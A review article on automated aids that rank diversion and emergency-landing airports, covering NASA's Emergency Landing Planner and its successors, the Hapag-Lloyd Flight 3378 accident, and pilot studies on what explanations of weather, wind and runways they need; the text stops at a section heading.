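# What pilots and controllers need from explanations of automated diversion and emergency landing advice

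## How a diversion is decided and what an automated aid computes

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. Diversions are rare, but choosing an airport can be hard. The crew has to weigh weather, runways, fuel, the state of the aircraft and the needs of the people on board, often within minutes and without all the facts. Since the late 2000s, researchers, first at NASA and later also in Germany, have built software to help with this choice. It evaluates the airports within reach, ranks them and recommends one, and a person makes the decision.

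That person, the operator, may be a pilot, an airline dispatcher, an air traffic controller or someone in a new role on the ground. The operator needs an explanation to make a sound decision about whether to accept a recommendation. An explanation here means whatever the aid shows about why it rates or recommends an airport as it does. Transparency is a broader term for how much the display shows the operator of the aid's inputs, reasoning and expected outcome.

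### Why flights divert and who decides

Most diversions begin with bad weather at the destination, a closed airport, a technical failure or a medical emergency. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) used six cases around Denver that cover these causes. A microburst, a violent downdraught from a storm, closes Denver. The weather at Colorado Springs falls below the limits for landing, and a disabled aircraft shuts the airport at Eagle. In the other three cases, a flight has just left Denver when a passenger falls ill, a windshield shatters, or the only working one of its two cabin pressurisation units fails. In two of these three cases, snow has closed Denver, so the flight cannot return there.

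A diversion is expensive for the airline and disrupts its schedule, and keeping that cost down can conflict with safety. Zhang, Storath and colleagues point out in *Resilience Through Appropriation* that when goals conflict like this, there is often no objectively correct decision.

The captain decides whether and where to divert, together with the first officer, and is responsible for the flight. The dispatcher works for the airline on the ground, follows its flights, and can recalculate fuel or look into other airports while the crew is busy flying. The controller keeps aircraft apart and clears them to fly a given route, altitude and approach. A controller can shorten a route or give a flight priority, but does not normally choose the airport. NASA kept this division of labour even in a concept that gives people on the ground a larger role. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following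 Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a simulation of this concept in which the ground operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the ground operator sends the route to the cockpit, and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it.

### Weather, runway and fuel terms

An airport's current weather report is called a METAR, and its forecast is called a TAF. Crews also get the airport's weather and runway information from a broadcast called ATIS. The visibility and ceiling in these reports largely determine whether a crew may land. The ceiling is the height of the lowest cloud layer that covers most of the sky. Every instrument approach has minimums, the lowest ceiling or visibility in which a crew may fly it. A standard instrument landing system uses radio beams to guide the aircraft down to the runway. With this system, the crew can typically descend to a decision altitude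 of about 200 feet, where it must either see the runway or climb away for another attempt, which is called a go-around.

The effect of wind depends on its direction relative to the runway. A headwind shortens the landing by lowering the aircraft's speed over the ground at touchdown, a tailwind lengthens it, and a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways. Braking action describes how well the wheels grip a wet, snowy or icy surface. The stop margin is the runway length minus the distance the aircraft needs to land and stop. For example, an aircraft that needs 2,300 metres has a margin of 700 metres on a 3,000-metre runway.

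Crews consider how much fuel they expect to have left on arrival. Part of that is the final reserve, which must still be in the tanks at landing, so crews cannot plan to use it. The reserve is usually enough fuel for a set number of minutes of holding (circling while waiting to land).

### FOR-DEC and situation awareness

A crew can follow a checklist to handle a failed pump, but no checklist gives the best airport for a sick passenger on a snowy evening. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) explains that airlines developed decision models for situations without a ready-made solution because many case studies had traced accidents partly to unstructured decisions. FOR-DEC, which came from Lufthansa and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is one of the most widely used models in Germany and other European countries. Hörmann's *FOR-DEC* (1994) presented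 it as a framework for training airline pilots in judgement. The letters stand for six steps, and *FOR-DEC* (2022), in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, attaches a plain question to each.

The crew first establishes the facts, which in a medical case include how ill the passenger is, where the aircraft is and how much fuel it has. The options are the airports within reach. Under risks and benefits, the crew considers what speaks for and against each one. The nearest may have no hospital close by, and the next may have a long runway but a low cloud ceiling. The dash in the name marks a pause here, before the crew commits to an option. Next come the decision and its execution, in which the crew settles who does what, when and how. For example, one pilot flies while the other requests a route and informs the cabin and the airline. In the last step, check, the crew asks whether everything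 is still in order and returns to the facts if it is not. A ranking aid contributes mostly to the options and the risks and benefits, and the quality of its output depends on the facts it is given.

The routine also depends on situation awareness. A commonly used model by the engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A pilot who sees that the fuel is falling faster than planned has reached the first level. Knowing that extra drag is the cause is the second, and working out where the tanks will run dry is the third.

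The same levels can describe what an operator understands about the aid itself. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a model in which the operator asks what the aid is proposing, why, and what to expect next. Endsley's model requires all three levels for full awareness, but this one does not, because under time pressure the proposal and its expected outcome may be enough, and reading the reasons could cause a harmful delay.

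### Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378

On 12 July 2000 an Airbus A310 left Chania, on Crete, for Hanover with 151 people and 16.8 tonnes of fuel on board. The landing gear would not retract fully, and after four attempts the crew left it down. The official Austrian investigation report, the Unfalluntersuchungsstelle's *Untersuchungsbericht Flugunfall mit dem Motorflugzeug Type Airbus A310 am 12. Juli 2000* (2006), describes what followed, with all times in UTC.

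Lowered gear adds a lot of drag, which the flight-management computer did not account for when it predicted the fuel left on arrival. The captain used the computer to plan a diversion to Munich, and it predicted a comfortable 3.3 tonnes of fuel at landing. Meanwhile, the copilot spent almost an hour trying to reach the airline, whose long-range radio station was out of order. The airline's operations centre proposed Stuttgart, where another aircraft was ready for the passengers, and later suggested Vienna in case the fuel for Munich looked doubtful. As the predicted fuel at Munich fell, the captain chose Vienna.

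At 09:57 the copilot made the only written fuel check of the flight. The aircraft had used half its fuel, 2.9 tonnes more than the flight plan allowed for that point. Both pilots still trusted the computer. Controllers kept granting shortcuts that reduced the remaining distance. This hid the problem by keeping the predicted fuel at Vienna almost unchanged until about 10:28.

At 10:34 the prediction dropped below 1.9 tonnes, the copilot's figure for 30 minutes of holding. Company rules now required a landing at the nearest suitable airport, and Zagreb was ten minutes away. The investigators found no sign that the crew reacted. At 10:53 the crew told Vienna's controllers that without a direct approach they would have to go to Graz. The crew mentioned the gear and the high fuel consumption only when a controller asked what was wrong, and added that there was no emergency. They declared an emergency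 at 11:07. Both engines stopped about 12 nautical miles from the runway, ran again briefly, and then stopped for good. The aircraft came down about 660 metres short of the runway. Twenty-six passengers had minor injuries, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

Zhang and colleagues cite the flight as a case of conflicting goals, in which the captain probably preferred Vienna for economic and operational reasons. The investigators, who had the flight recorders and the crew's statements, attributed the choice to the fuel figure on the computer. They also listed as causes extreme workload and stress, misleading documentation, and dispatchers who never checked the fuel, although the airline's manual said crews would get that support. Airbus objected that it had never designed the computer to predict fuel with the gear down. The Airbus manual ruled out that use, and the airline's checklist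 omitted the manufacturer's instruction to calculate the consumption separately.

The captain insisted that the crew had used FOR-DEC for every decision, which may well be true. The investigators recommended that the airline teach the method's limits, including how gathering facts can mask a problem. The crew had a precise, constantly updated number but did not know what it left out. A diversion aid can put an operator in the same position.

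### How the Emergency Landing Planner works

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner (ELP) was originally a cockpit aid for damaged aircraft. It followed research into control systems that help a pilot steer after a structural failure, such as the loss of all hydraulics on United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. Once the aircraft is under control, the pilot must choose where to land, and damage makes the pilot's intuition about that unreliable. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) described a program that could propose landing sites within seconds.

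The planner starts from the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and direction, and from its flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, bank angles and descent rates at which the pilot can still control the aircraft. It also uses the dimensions, weather, emergency services and surrounding population of each runway within range. The obstacles it considers are terrain, built-up areas, restricted airspace, rain and storms on radar, and reported icing or turbulence. It models each obstacle as a column with an outline, a floor and a top. Terrain is a hard obstacle that no route may touch, while the others are soft obstacles that a route may cross, though doing so adds to its risk.

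The first prototype drew lines between the corners of these columns and added passages over, under and through them. A later version, used in a full-motion simulator, searches differently, as Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues describe in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*. The program scatters 1,000 points across the region and joins each to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives a network of 100,000 possible legs. A standard search method called A* then looks for the best path to each runway. *Demonstration of the Emergency Landing Planner*, by Kurklu, Meuleau and colleagues, explains that a path's score is found by multiplying together the chances of success on each leg. A second search shortens and smooths the result. The program produces the whole list in less than six seconds, so it can update the list whenever the aircraft moves on, the weather changes or something else breaks.

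The 2009 paper's risk model has four parts. For the route, p is the chance of keeping control over one nautical mile, so the chance over D miles in clear air is p^D. In bad weather of severity S, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme), the chance becomes (p × 0.9^S)^D. Each turn lowers the chance slightly, and a further factor of 0.99 per mile accounts for the possibility that the damage gets worse.

These values are absurd if taken literally. They would give a sound aircraft a 35% chance of getting through ten miles of light weather and about a 0.5% chance in extreme weather. The deterioration factor alone would reduce the chance of completing a 100-mile flight to 37%. Meuleau and colleagues concede that their value for extreme weather may be too low. They wanted a rough ranking method that steers the search away from storms and long routes, and the values can serve that purpose.

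On the approach, the ceiling does not reduce the chance of success if it is at least 1,000 feet above the decision altitude. Below that, the chance falls linearly to zero at the decision altitude. Visibility is treated in the same way, so the chance starts to fall below three miles and reaches zero at half a mile. A ceiling 600 feet above the decision altitude and a visibility of two miles each give 0.6, and the model multiplies them to get 0.36. The model also counts people on the ground, assuming that a crash kills everyone within a tenth of a square mile. A city under the approach therefore adds little risk if the aircraft is controllable and the weather is good, but a great deal otherwise.

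The rule of thumb for runway length is 40 feet for every knot of groundspeed. An aircraft landing at 140 knots into a 20-knot headwind needs 4,800 feet. A damaged aircraft that has to land at 180 knots in still air needs 7,200 feet, and poor braking can double either figure. If the runway is too short, the chance of success shrinks in proportion, so a 6,000-foot runway gives a factor of 0.83 when the aircraft needs 7,200 feet. Width, landing speed and crosswind contribute further factors.

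The last factor is the airport's fire and medical services. Good services leave the landing risk unchanged, while a complete lack of them squares the chance of success. With 150 people on board and a 90% chance of success on the runway, the expected loss of life is 15 with good services. With none, the chance of success falls to 81% and the expected loss of life rises to 28.5.

The planner measures all four parts in expected loss of life and lists the runways from lowest to highest risk. In one test over Arizona, it put runway 03 at Flagstaff first. Runway 21 at the same airport was closer and had better winds, but the route to it passed through a line of thunderstorms. When the researchers reduced the aircraft's range, it could no longer fly around the storms, and the runways at Winslow moved to the top of the list.

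In the simulator, the list appeared on the small text screen that pilots use to enter routes, five options to a page. Each entry gave the airport, the runway and its length, and the distance and bearing, with two-letter codes for the main risks: RL for runway length and CE for a ceiling close to the minimums. If a pilot selected an entry, its route appeared on the navigation display. The list did not include a risk figure, and the designers had not intended to show one.

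The planner also rests on the large assumption that someone knows the damaged aircraft's flight envelope. Meuleau and colleagues give the example of a damaged left wing that leaks fuel. At first the aircraft tends to roll left. As the wing gets lighter, the tendency reverses, so whether a left or right crosswind is better depends on how long the aircraft takes to reach the runway.

### From damaged aircraft to ordinary diversions

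NASA next moved the planner to the ground. It was studying airliners with a single pilot on board, who would get help from a ground operator whose role was somewhere between dispatcher and first officer. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, put the ELP on the ground operator's station without changing the inputs to its risk model. The larger screen had room for more than two-letter codes.

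The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP) came out of this work. NASA slides by Brandt, Russell and colleagues date the ELP to 2007–2012 and the ACFP to 2013–2017. The ELP was for control failures, physical damage and fires, where time and safety outweighed everything else. The ACFP was for weather diversions, medical emergencies and less critical failures. The version Sadler and colleagues used ran the ELP's algorithm on runways within 200 nautical miles of the aircraft.

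In an ordinary diversion, several airports may be safe enough, so the choice depends on other criteria. The later ACFP of Brandt and colleagues also scores fuel, distance, medical care and other services, and combines the scores using factor weights, which set how much each criterion counts. The weights start from a preset for the type of event, and the operator can change them. In a medical emergency near Denver, the tool recommended Cheyenne, even though Denver was closer to the aircraft, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three miles from the airport.

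The published lists of factors for both tools omit other air traffic, so a controller may have reason to refuse or change the top-ranked route. Newer planners have begun to include traffic. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) combines ground risk with the time a landing path spends in congested airspace, estimated from recorded flights around Washington, D.C.

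### What the number means

Published accounts of these tools differ on what the result means, and the differences are not simply chronological. Dao and colleagues still described a ranking by expected loss of life in 2015, although Ho and colleagues had shown pilots a result with a different meaning in 2014.

| Version | What the result expresses | Emergency or medical facilities | Risk figure on the display |
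|---|---|---|---|
| ELP, Meuleau and colleagues, 2009 | Expected loss of life | Counted | None |
| ELP, Ho and colleagues, 2014 | Chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt | Ignored by the planner, but shown to pilots | Percentage, in some conditions |
| ACFP, Sadler and colleagues | Chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt | Not among the main factors | Percentage, in some conditions |
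| ACFP, Brandt and colleagues | Overall score from weighted factors | Counted, with a weight of their own | Factor values and weights, in one condition |

The 2009 model and the 2014 experiment differ most in how they treat failure. The 2009 model multiplies the chance of failure by the number of people on board, as if every failure killed them all. In the 2014 experiment, failure meant only that the first attempt at landing did not succeed. Pilots read a risk statement that gave the estimated chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt, which was 34% in one example. With 150 people on board, the 2009 model would convert the remaining 66% into 99 expected deaths. The pilots were meant to understand it as the chance of not landing the first time, which would most likely mean a go-around. Ho and colleagues had to explain in training that the figure did not imply a 66%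 chance of crashing.

The percentage also does not reflect why the flight is diverting. The planner in that experiment had no information about the sick passenger, so a runway with a high percentage could still be far from the care that passenger needed.

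## Finding out what pilots need from an explanation

Pilots may have questions that an explanation built directly from the planner's risk factors would not answer. Researchers have looked for these questions by breaking the diversion decision into tasks, questioning pilots after simulated flights, asking them about diversions they had flown themselves, and watching them use prototypes. Each approach has uncovered needs that the others missed. Nearly all the people they asked were pilots, and none of the studies below reports interviews with controllers.

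### Breaking the decision into tasks

Before Ho and colleagues designed the displays for their 2014 experiment, they did a task analysis, a systematic breakdown of what a person has to do to reach a goal. They drew on published research, experts with military and civil transport experience, and interviews with current and retired commercial pilots. The goal at the top of their chart was to find the best alternative runway and the path to it. Below it they listed six tasks with 20 subtasks and the information the pilot needs for each subtask, starting from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The experts then reviewed and corrected the chart over several rounds.

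| Task | What the pilot has to work out or do |
|---|---|
| Assess the aircraft's current state | Position; altitude and speed; surrounding terrain |
| Assess how well the aircraft can fly | Control left after any damage; range on the remaining fuel |
| Locate alternative runways | Distance and flying time to each |
| Assess the quality of those runways | Runway attributes; weather; braking conditions; emergency facilities, if needed |
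| Examine the routes and obstacles | Difficulty of each route; obstacles; ceiling and visibility on the way; after damage, the risk of further deterioration and of changes to the aircraft's configuration |
| Select the best runway | Compare the closest runways; decide which factors are essential; replan the path; fly it |

A designer can use such a chart to check whether the display supplies what each subtask requires. The chart also shows where a ranking makes a judgement that would otherwise be the pilot's. For example, one subtask is deciding which factors are essential, but a planner with a fixed risk model does this before the pilot sees the list.

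The chart, though, has no subtask for consulting a controller or the airline, or for checking the choice later, which is the last step of FOR-DEC. The 12 pilots in the experiment asked for the views of both air traffic control and dispatch, among other information. They also often judged a runway's safety by their own ability to land there, which the chart does not cover.

### Questions after a simulated flight

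Dao and colleagues questioned 35 airline pilots who had just used the ELP as ground operators. Each operator had a copy of the distant aircraft's cockpit displays. An experienced airline pilot working with the researchers flew the aircraft alone, and laboratory staff played the controllers. When something went wrong, such as a fire in a wheel well, the operator pressed a button to get the ranked list of options. The operator could then step through them, see each route on the traffic display and read a short explanation. Each pilot filled in a questionnaire after each of six trials, giving 210 responses per question.

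Over 80% of the pilots looked at one or more other airports or runways before accepting the top choice, and 43% of these looked at only one. Dao and colleagues took the short search as a sign of trust, and took the small number of pilots who skipped it as a sign that the trust was not blind. The evidence for both readings is weak, because the script required the pilots to end up with the top recommendation, which gave them little reason to study the alternatives. For the same reason, the finding that pilots left the recommended route unchanged in 74% of trials means little.

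The script had less influence on whether pilots understood the recommendation. In 73% of trials they indicated that they knew why the planner had ranked its top choice first. In the rest, about 57 trials, they apparently did not. The 73% may overstate their understanding, because pilots picked the reasons from a list that included distance, runway size, weather and approaches. As Dao and colleagues acknowledge, an experienced pilot could guess these without any explanation. Some pilots added reasons such as familiarity with the airport or deferring to the captain. The planner's risk model includes neither, so these pilots were probably explaining the crew's choice rather than the planner's ranking.

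The pilots mostly liked the tool. In 60% of trials they agreed or strongly agreed that it had eased the emergency. In 43% they thought they could have picked an airport just as easily without it, and in another 39% they left that question blank. The researchers suspected that pilots left it blank when they were unsure, since they skipped the question about easing the emergency in only 2% of trials.

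The debriefings at the end of each day were more useful to a designer than the percentages. One pilot had "no clue why the recommendations were picked". Others did not know the criteria or wanted to know what determined the order. One objected that the tool "didn't tell me why it didn't take the closest airport" as the nearest suitable one. Pilots learn to think in terms of the nearest suitable airport, so when the closest one is not at the top of the list, they want to know what made it unsuitable. To answer that, the display has to compare the recommended runway with the airport the pilot expected, as well as list the runway's strengths.

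NASA's team expected operators to find the ACFP's rankings more transparent if they had set some of the weights and constraints themselves.

### Past diversions and two prototypes

A research group in Munich began with diversions that pilots had already experienced. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported on the first three pilots in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, and Zhang and colleagues later reported on all eight. Seven flew for German airlines, and the eighth had a fighter-pilot background and test-flew passenger aircraft. They averaged more than 10,000 flying hours.

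Each two-hour session started with a shortened form of the Critical Decision Method, an interview technique for drawing out expert knowledge. The pilot recalled one difficult diversion, or a simulator exercise if the pilot had no real one to describe. The interviewer drew a timeline, the pilot corrected it, and the interviewer then asked what information and goals had mattered at each point.

This brought out reasoning that is missing from the NASA chart. One pilot bound for Hamburg had landed at an airport on the way instead of at Hanover, his planned alternate. He expected much of the Hamburg traffic to divert to Hanover. If controllers then put him in a holding pattern, he could run down to minimum fuel and have nowhere else to go. He was judging each airport partly by the options it would leave him. He also said that if the landing gear would not come down, he would need to know whether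 an airport's fire service could lay a foam carpet and evacuate 180 people. He doubted that any system could cover every such detail.

The interviews also showed that when time is short, pilots mostly check whether the first available option is feasible. When they have more time, they compare several options and consider the airline's interests. An explanation therefore has to support both a quick check and a detailed comparison.

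In the second part of the session, the researchers demonstrated two mock-ups over a video call, using the case of a passenger with a heart attack. One ranked airports. The pilot started from suggested criteria for that type of emergency, chose which to use, set an acceptable range for each and ordered them by importance. The example called for a landing within 40 minutes, a stop margin of more than 200 metres and a hospital less than 3 kilometres from the airport. The screen then listed airports from best to worst, showing values in green if they clearly met a criterion and in red if they clearly did not.

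The other mock-up gave hints but no recommendation. It marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, even before any emergency, which the researchers call continuous support. Clicking on a mark opened a short explanation. In normal flight, for example, it warned that heavy traffic could mean a long wait at Frankfurt. Once the pilot entered a medical emergency into the system, it gave the traffic less weight, because the crew could declare an emergency. It also added a warning about an airport with an unreliable rescue helicopter service.

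Five pilots praised the hints for their transparency, but only two said the same of the ranking. This is surprising, because the ranking displayed the criteria and values behind it, while the hints only described what could go wrong at a given airport, without showing how the software reached its conclusions. The pilots wanted to know where the information came from and how old it was. None asked how either system would work internally. One suggested linking each conclusion to the raw data, preferably in the briefing documents that crews already use.

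### Relying on an aid without questioning it each time

The researchers then asked the pilots to imagine that the airport that looked best was inside a no-fly zone the aid did not know about. The pilots disliked the premise, and seven of the eight said they would have to be able to rely on the system before using it at all. One said that having to keep wondering what it had missed "occupies me more than making the decision myself".

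Yet six pilots said they would double-check the aid's output, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. Five raised the risk of overreliance, which is following the aid when their own knowledge or a simple check would have shown it to be wrong.

Much research on decision aids treats the user as a supervisor who judges, case by case, how far to trust the output, with explanations to help. The pilots refused this role during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two attitudes fit together if pilots adapt the aid to their own way of deciding. They call this appropriation, the computer scientist Alan Dix's term for the ways people adapt technology to purposes its designers did not foresee.

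They propose three ways to make it possible. The first is transparency about the reasons for an evaluation. The second is control, which they call directability. Pilots wanted to set criteria and hide airports they had ruled out, but when time was short, they also wanted a useful answer without having to enter anything. The third is continuous support, which lets pilots get to know the aid on ordinary flights. One pilot estimated that he had experienced four or five diversions in 12 years, too few to become familiar with a tool that appears only in emergencies. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a later experiment that tested recommendations and continuous support separately and together.

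Appropriation describes well how pilots want to work, but it solves only part of the problem. The control that lets pilots hide the airport and carry on helps only those who already know about the no-fly zone. Others may not think to check. A display of the sources the aid has used and when it last updated them could help, and is close to what the pilots requested. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers have focused too narrowly on the question of when to trust an output, though they do not dismiss it.

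One of the first three pilots mentioned another influence on trust. If something went wrong, he said, he could show a court a screenshot of what an officially certified aid had recommended. Storath and colleagues note that this could encourage pilots to follow the aid when in doubt. Better explanations might not remove that incentive.

### Feedback from pilots who tried an aid

The Munich pilots commented on a demonstration. In *HARVIS*, Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022) put a working rerouting assistant on a tablet in an A320 simulator in Toulouse. Eight professional pilots flew from Málaga towards Munich, once with an engine failure and once with a medical emergency. The assistant ranked the airports within reach and colour-coded their advantages and drawbacks. Pilots could ask for details by touch or voice.

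All eight found the assistant useful. Seven would use it in operations, and the eighth would not use it as currently designed. Their main complaint was that it displayed too much. They wanted fewer airports and a more concise layout. Four wanted a more visual display, such as a map, while three thought a map would make no difference.

They also missed having a copilot to help them make sense of the facts and question their reasons for preferring one airport to another. The assistant processed more data than a colleague could, but it only presented facts and did neither of these things. Bejarano and colleagues say it lacked an interpretative layer. NASA's pilots wanted to know why the tool had chosen an airport, whereas these pilots also wanted someone or something to test their own choice.

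The pilots' choices showed what they cared about. In the six engine-failure decisions that Bejarano and colleagues describe, only one pilot took the assistant's first option. Two chose longer runways, two flew further to airports they knew that had maintenance hangars, and one continued to a large airport where he was sure of finding mechanics. In the medical case, half the pilots passed over closer airports for a large one where they expected better care. Pilots who knew the area decided more quickly, so those who have landed there many times may not need an explanation that helps a newcomer.

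Some of the Toulouse pilots said they would trust the assistant more if they knew more about how its information was produced, how reliable it was and how old it was. This seems to conflict with the lack of interest shown in Munich. Timing may explain the difference, since a pilot can learn how a planner works in training and still want only the reasons for recommending a particular airport during an emergency, but neither study tested this.

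DLR has gone furthest in combining interviews with trials. Its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), in development since 2021, evaluates alternate airports in an emergency. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) reports that pilots in early interviews worried that they might not understand the results, or that interpreting them would take too much effort. Pilots then thought aloud while using a simple mock-up, with researchers supplying the supposedly automatic results.

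The team concluded from this that the display should offer small pieces of information from the calculation instead of trying to explain the algorithm. Pilots combine these pieces with their own knowledge to explain the result to themselves. *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit* (Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies, 2024) presents this concept, and *Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, 2026) sets out to develop and validate it further. The approach suits experienced crews, but it depends on pilots interpreting each piece of information as the designers intended.

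Seven airline pilots then tried the system in an A321 simulator, in five emergencies. They agreed that it helped them choose an airport and made them aware of more options and factors. They wanted the system to use wording closer to their own terminology, estimate the fuel left on approach to the chosen airport, and show which backup options would remain. The last request matches the reasoning of the pilot who avoided Hanover.

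Newer feedback mostly adds detail to earlier findings. In *LeRAAT* (2025), three professional pilots tried an advisory tool built on a large language model during simulated failures. All three singled out its ability to evaluate nearby airports and recommend where to go. One, a current A320 pilot, valued being told "where you can go, and for which reasons". All three wanted to speak to the tool instead of typing.

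A larger DLR study, presented at the German aerospace congress in 2025, found that pilots needed operational information about airports, a need the simulator trials had only touched on. For *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed another ranking tool to 14 pilots online. In one scenario, a jammed rudder limited the crosswind in which the aircraft could land. In the other, a hydraulic failure meant the crew could not raise the landing gear again once it was down. Thirteen pilots said the filter for their airline's airports did not cover the airline's operational needs. They wanted to know whether an airport had the right maintenance and ground handling for their aircraft, and whether a second, independent runway was available if one closed.

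Paul and colleagues chose failures that left time to think, because they expected that pilots who had to land immediately would take the next suitable airport without using the tool much. The requests they collected therefore apply to slower diversions, and a crew with smoke in the cabin might want far less explanation.

### What stated wishes can show

Comments like these are useful for finding omissions. Pilots noticed that a tool did not account for the closest airport, the airline's needs or the options left after a diversion. A designer working only from the risk model could have overlooked all three.

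Preferences between designs are less dependable. After three interviews, Storath and colleagues thought that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive hints. Among all eight, however, five preferred the ranking and two the hints, while five said they would like a combination. Four had not noticed much difference in what the two mock-ups did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference for the ranking largely to its tidier screen and the way it made good options stand out. The pilots also disagreed about which design would be faster under time pressure, which none of them could test in a demonstration.

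The same caution applies to claims about speed. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) reports that 11 of 14 pilots said its system helped them decide faster. This figure apparently comes from a study by Paul and colleagues, who did not time the pilots. Bejarano and colleagues measured average times of 4 minutes 37 seconds for the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds for the medical case. They considered these times short compared with the usual process, but no pilot flew the same scenarios without the assistant.

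Pilots can also believe they understand a display when they do not. Those who tried DLR's advisory system generally said they could understand its information, but some misread the small green and red arrows beside each factor. The arrows showed how important the factor was to the rating, but these pilots thought they forecast whether conditions would improve or worsen. Some pilots also thought red text marked a value outside the permitted limits, while others thought it marked one the system merely rated as bad. An interviewer who had only asked whether the display was clear would probably have missed both problems.

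What pilots consider important may not be what keeps them safe. Ho and colleagues recount an earlier simulator study of the ELP in which many pilots preferred long runways, even when shorter ones had better weather and wind. Pilots who chose a worse option with a longer runway tended to crash fatally. If a designer had asked these pilots what a display should emphasise, they might well have said runway length, and emphasising it could have reinforced their mistake.

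## The facts to show for each airport

Pilots' main difficulty in a diversion is gathering and combining information from several sources, according to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), the Munich researchers' review of their own work. A display that brings the facts together can therefore help even without a recommendation. Of the 32 pilots in *Beyond Recommendations*, 30 saw the quick overview as the greatest benefit, though six found the amount of information overwhelming.

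The fullest list of what pilots want comes from the 2014 experiment by Ho and colleagues. For each option, the display already gave the weather, approach type, runway number and length, distance, bearing, and ratings of the airport's facilities. Afterwards, the 12 pilots named what was missing. Ho and colleagues do not report how many pilots made each request, so the requests can't be ranked by importance.

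### Weather now and at the time of landing

Pilots tend to look at the weather first. Schmitz and Buch, in *DLR-Projekt NICo*, talked 11 airline pilots through two technical failures and gave them each piece of information only when they asked for it. With one exception, the pilots asked about the weather at more airports than they asked about runways. One checked the weather at nine airports, picked the most promising, and only then asked for its forecast and runway data.

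The pilots in Ho's study wanted the weather in METAR code instead of words. Pilots read the code every day, and its fixed order makes it easy to compare airports. The Munich display gave each element of the weather its own column, and one pilot complained that showing a visibility of 10,000 metres or more was redundant. A compact report that highlights only the elements likely to cause trouble would meet both wishes.

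A METAR reports an airport's current weather, but the flight may not land for another 40 minutes. Ho's pilots therefore asked for forecasts and trends. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes a DLR tablet application that recommends three airports. Pilots who helped develop it asked for a weather analysis covering expected changes up to the predicted landing time, which the application now includes.

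Forecasts need their own explanation. One pilot in Schmitz and Buch's study warned that an airport broadcast can report "no significant change" shortly before the weather gets much worse. A TAF may give a 30% chance of fog, for example, and an aid that plans for the worst case will lower the airport's rating for fog that probably won't appear. Schmitz and Buch suggest flagging such cases so that pilots know the poor rating is based on a possibility.

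The weather along the route matters too, and Ho's pilots wanted more information about it. Niermann and colleagues point out that perfect conditions at an airport don't help if the route there passes through thunderstorms or closed airspace. The ACFP that Sadler and colleagues tested took account of weather along the route, partly from other pilots' reports. A list of airports with a METAR beside each would omit that weather.

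Pilots need to compare the reported ceiling and visibility with the approach minimums. The pilots in Ho's study objected to an explanation that called the visibility unsafe and wanted it to say that the weather "was at minimums". A crew may fly an approach when the weather is exactly at the minimums, so a pilot may disagree that it is unsafe. An explanation such as "Visibility 600 metres, minimum 550" would let the crew check the comparison against the approach chart.

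The minimum that applies to an aircraft on a given day may differ from the published one. Instrument landing system approaches range from CAT I to CAT III, with progressively lower minimums. In Schmitz and Buch's first case, a flight from Dublin to Vigo lost one of its hydraulic systems, which ruled out CAT III landings. Fog at Vigo had reduced visibility almost to CAT III conditions, and all 11 pilots decided against landing there. A display that checked visibility only against the airport's equipment could have rated Vigo as usable.

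### Wind on each runway

A METAR gives the wind's direction and speed but not the headwind or tailwind on a particular runway, so Ho's pilots asked to see that figure already calculated. For wind at speed V and angle θ to the runway, the headwind is V × cos θ and the crosswind is V × sin θ.

Suppose a 20-knot wind blows 50 degrees off the runway. The headwind is 20 × 0.643, or 12.9 knots, and the crosswind is 20 × 0.766, or 15.3 knots. An airliner with no faults can normally land in that crosswind, but not with the jammed rudder in one of Paul and colleagues' scenarios, which lowers the crosswind limit to 15 knots. Pilots use the rudder to line up the nose with the runway just before touchdown and to keep the aircraft straight afterwards.

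The number of digits also matters. Rounded to whole knots, the crosswind in the example would show as 15 against a limit of 15, and the runway would appear to pass. Even 15.3 is more precise than the wind report supports. A METAR gives wind direction to the nearest 10 degrees, so the true angle could be anywhere from 45 to 55 degrees and the crosswind anywhere from 14.1 to 16.4 knots. A gust of 25 knots would raise the crosswind to 19.2 knots. Schmitz and Buch's pilots wanted few values on the display, but with margins and tolerances. In this example, the display could show "crosswind 15, gusts 19, limit 15 with rudder jammed".

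Landing in the opposite direction leaves the crosswind unchanged but turns the headwind into a 12.9-knot tailwind, which exceeds the 10-knot limit of many airliners. The aircraft would also touch down almost 26 knots faster over the ground, which by the ELP's rule of thumb adds about 1,000 feet to the runway it needs. Ho's pilots wanted the aid to offer only runways in use. That would usually rule out such landings, because aircraft normally land into the wind.

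An aircraft's limits change with its condition, so the same wind may need a warning on one flight and none on another. The Munich aid did not highlight a 16-knot crosswind in normal flight but could do so after an engine failure. Paul and colleagues' prototype showed unsuitable runways in red, and pilots could move the pointer over one to see the reason, such as too much crosswind, too little runway or weather below the minimums.

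### Runway and terrain

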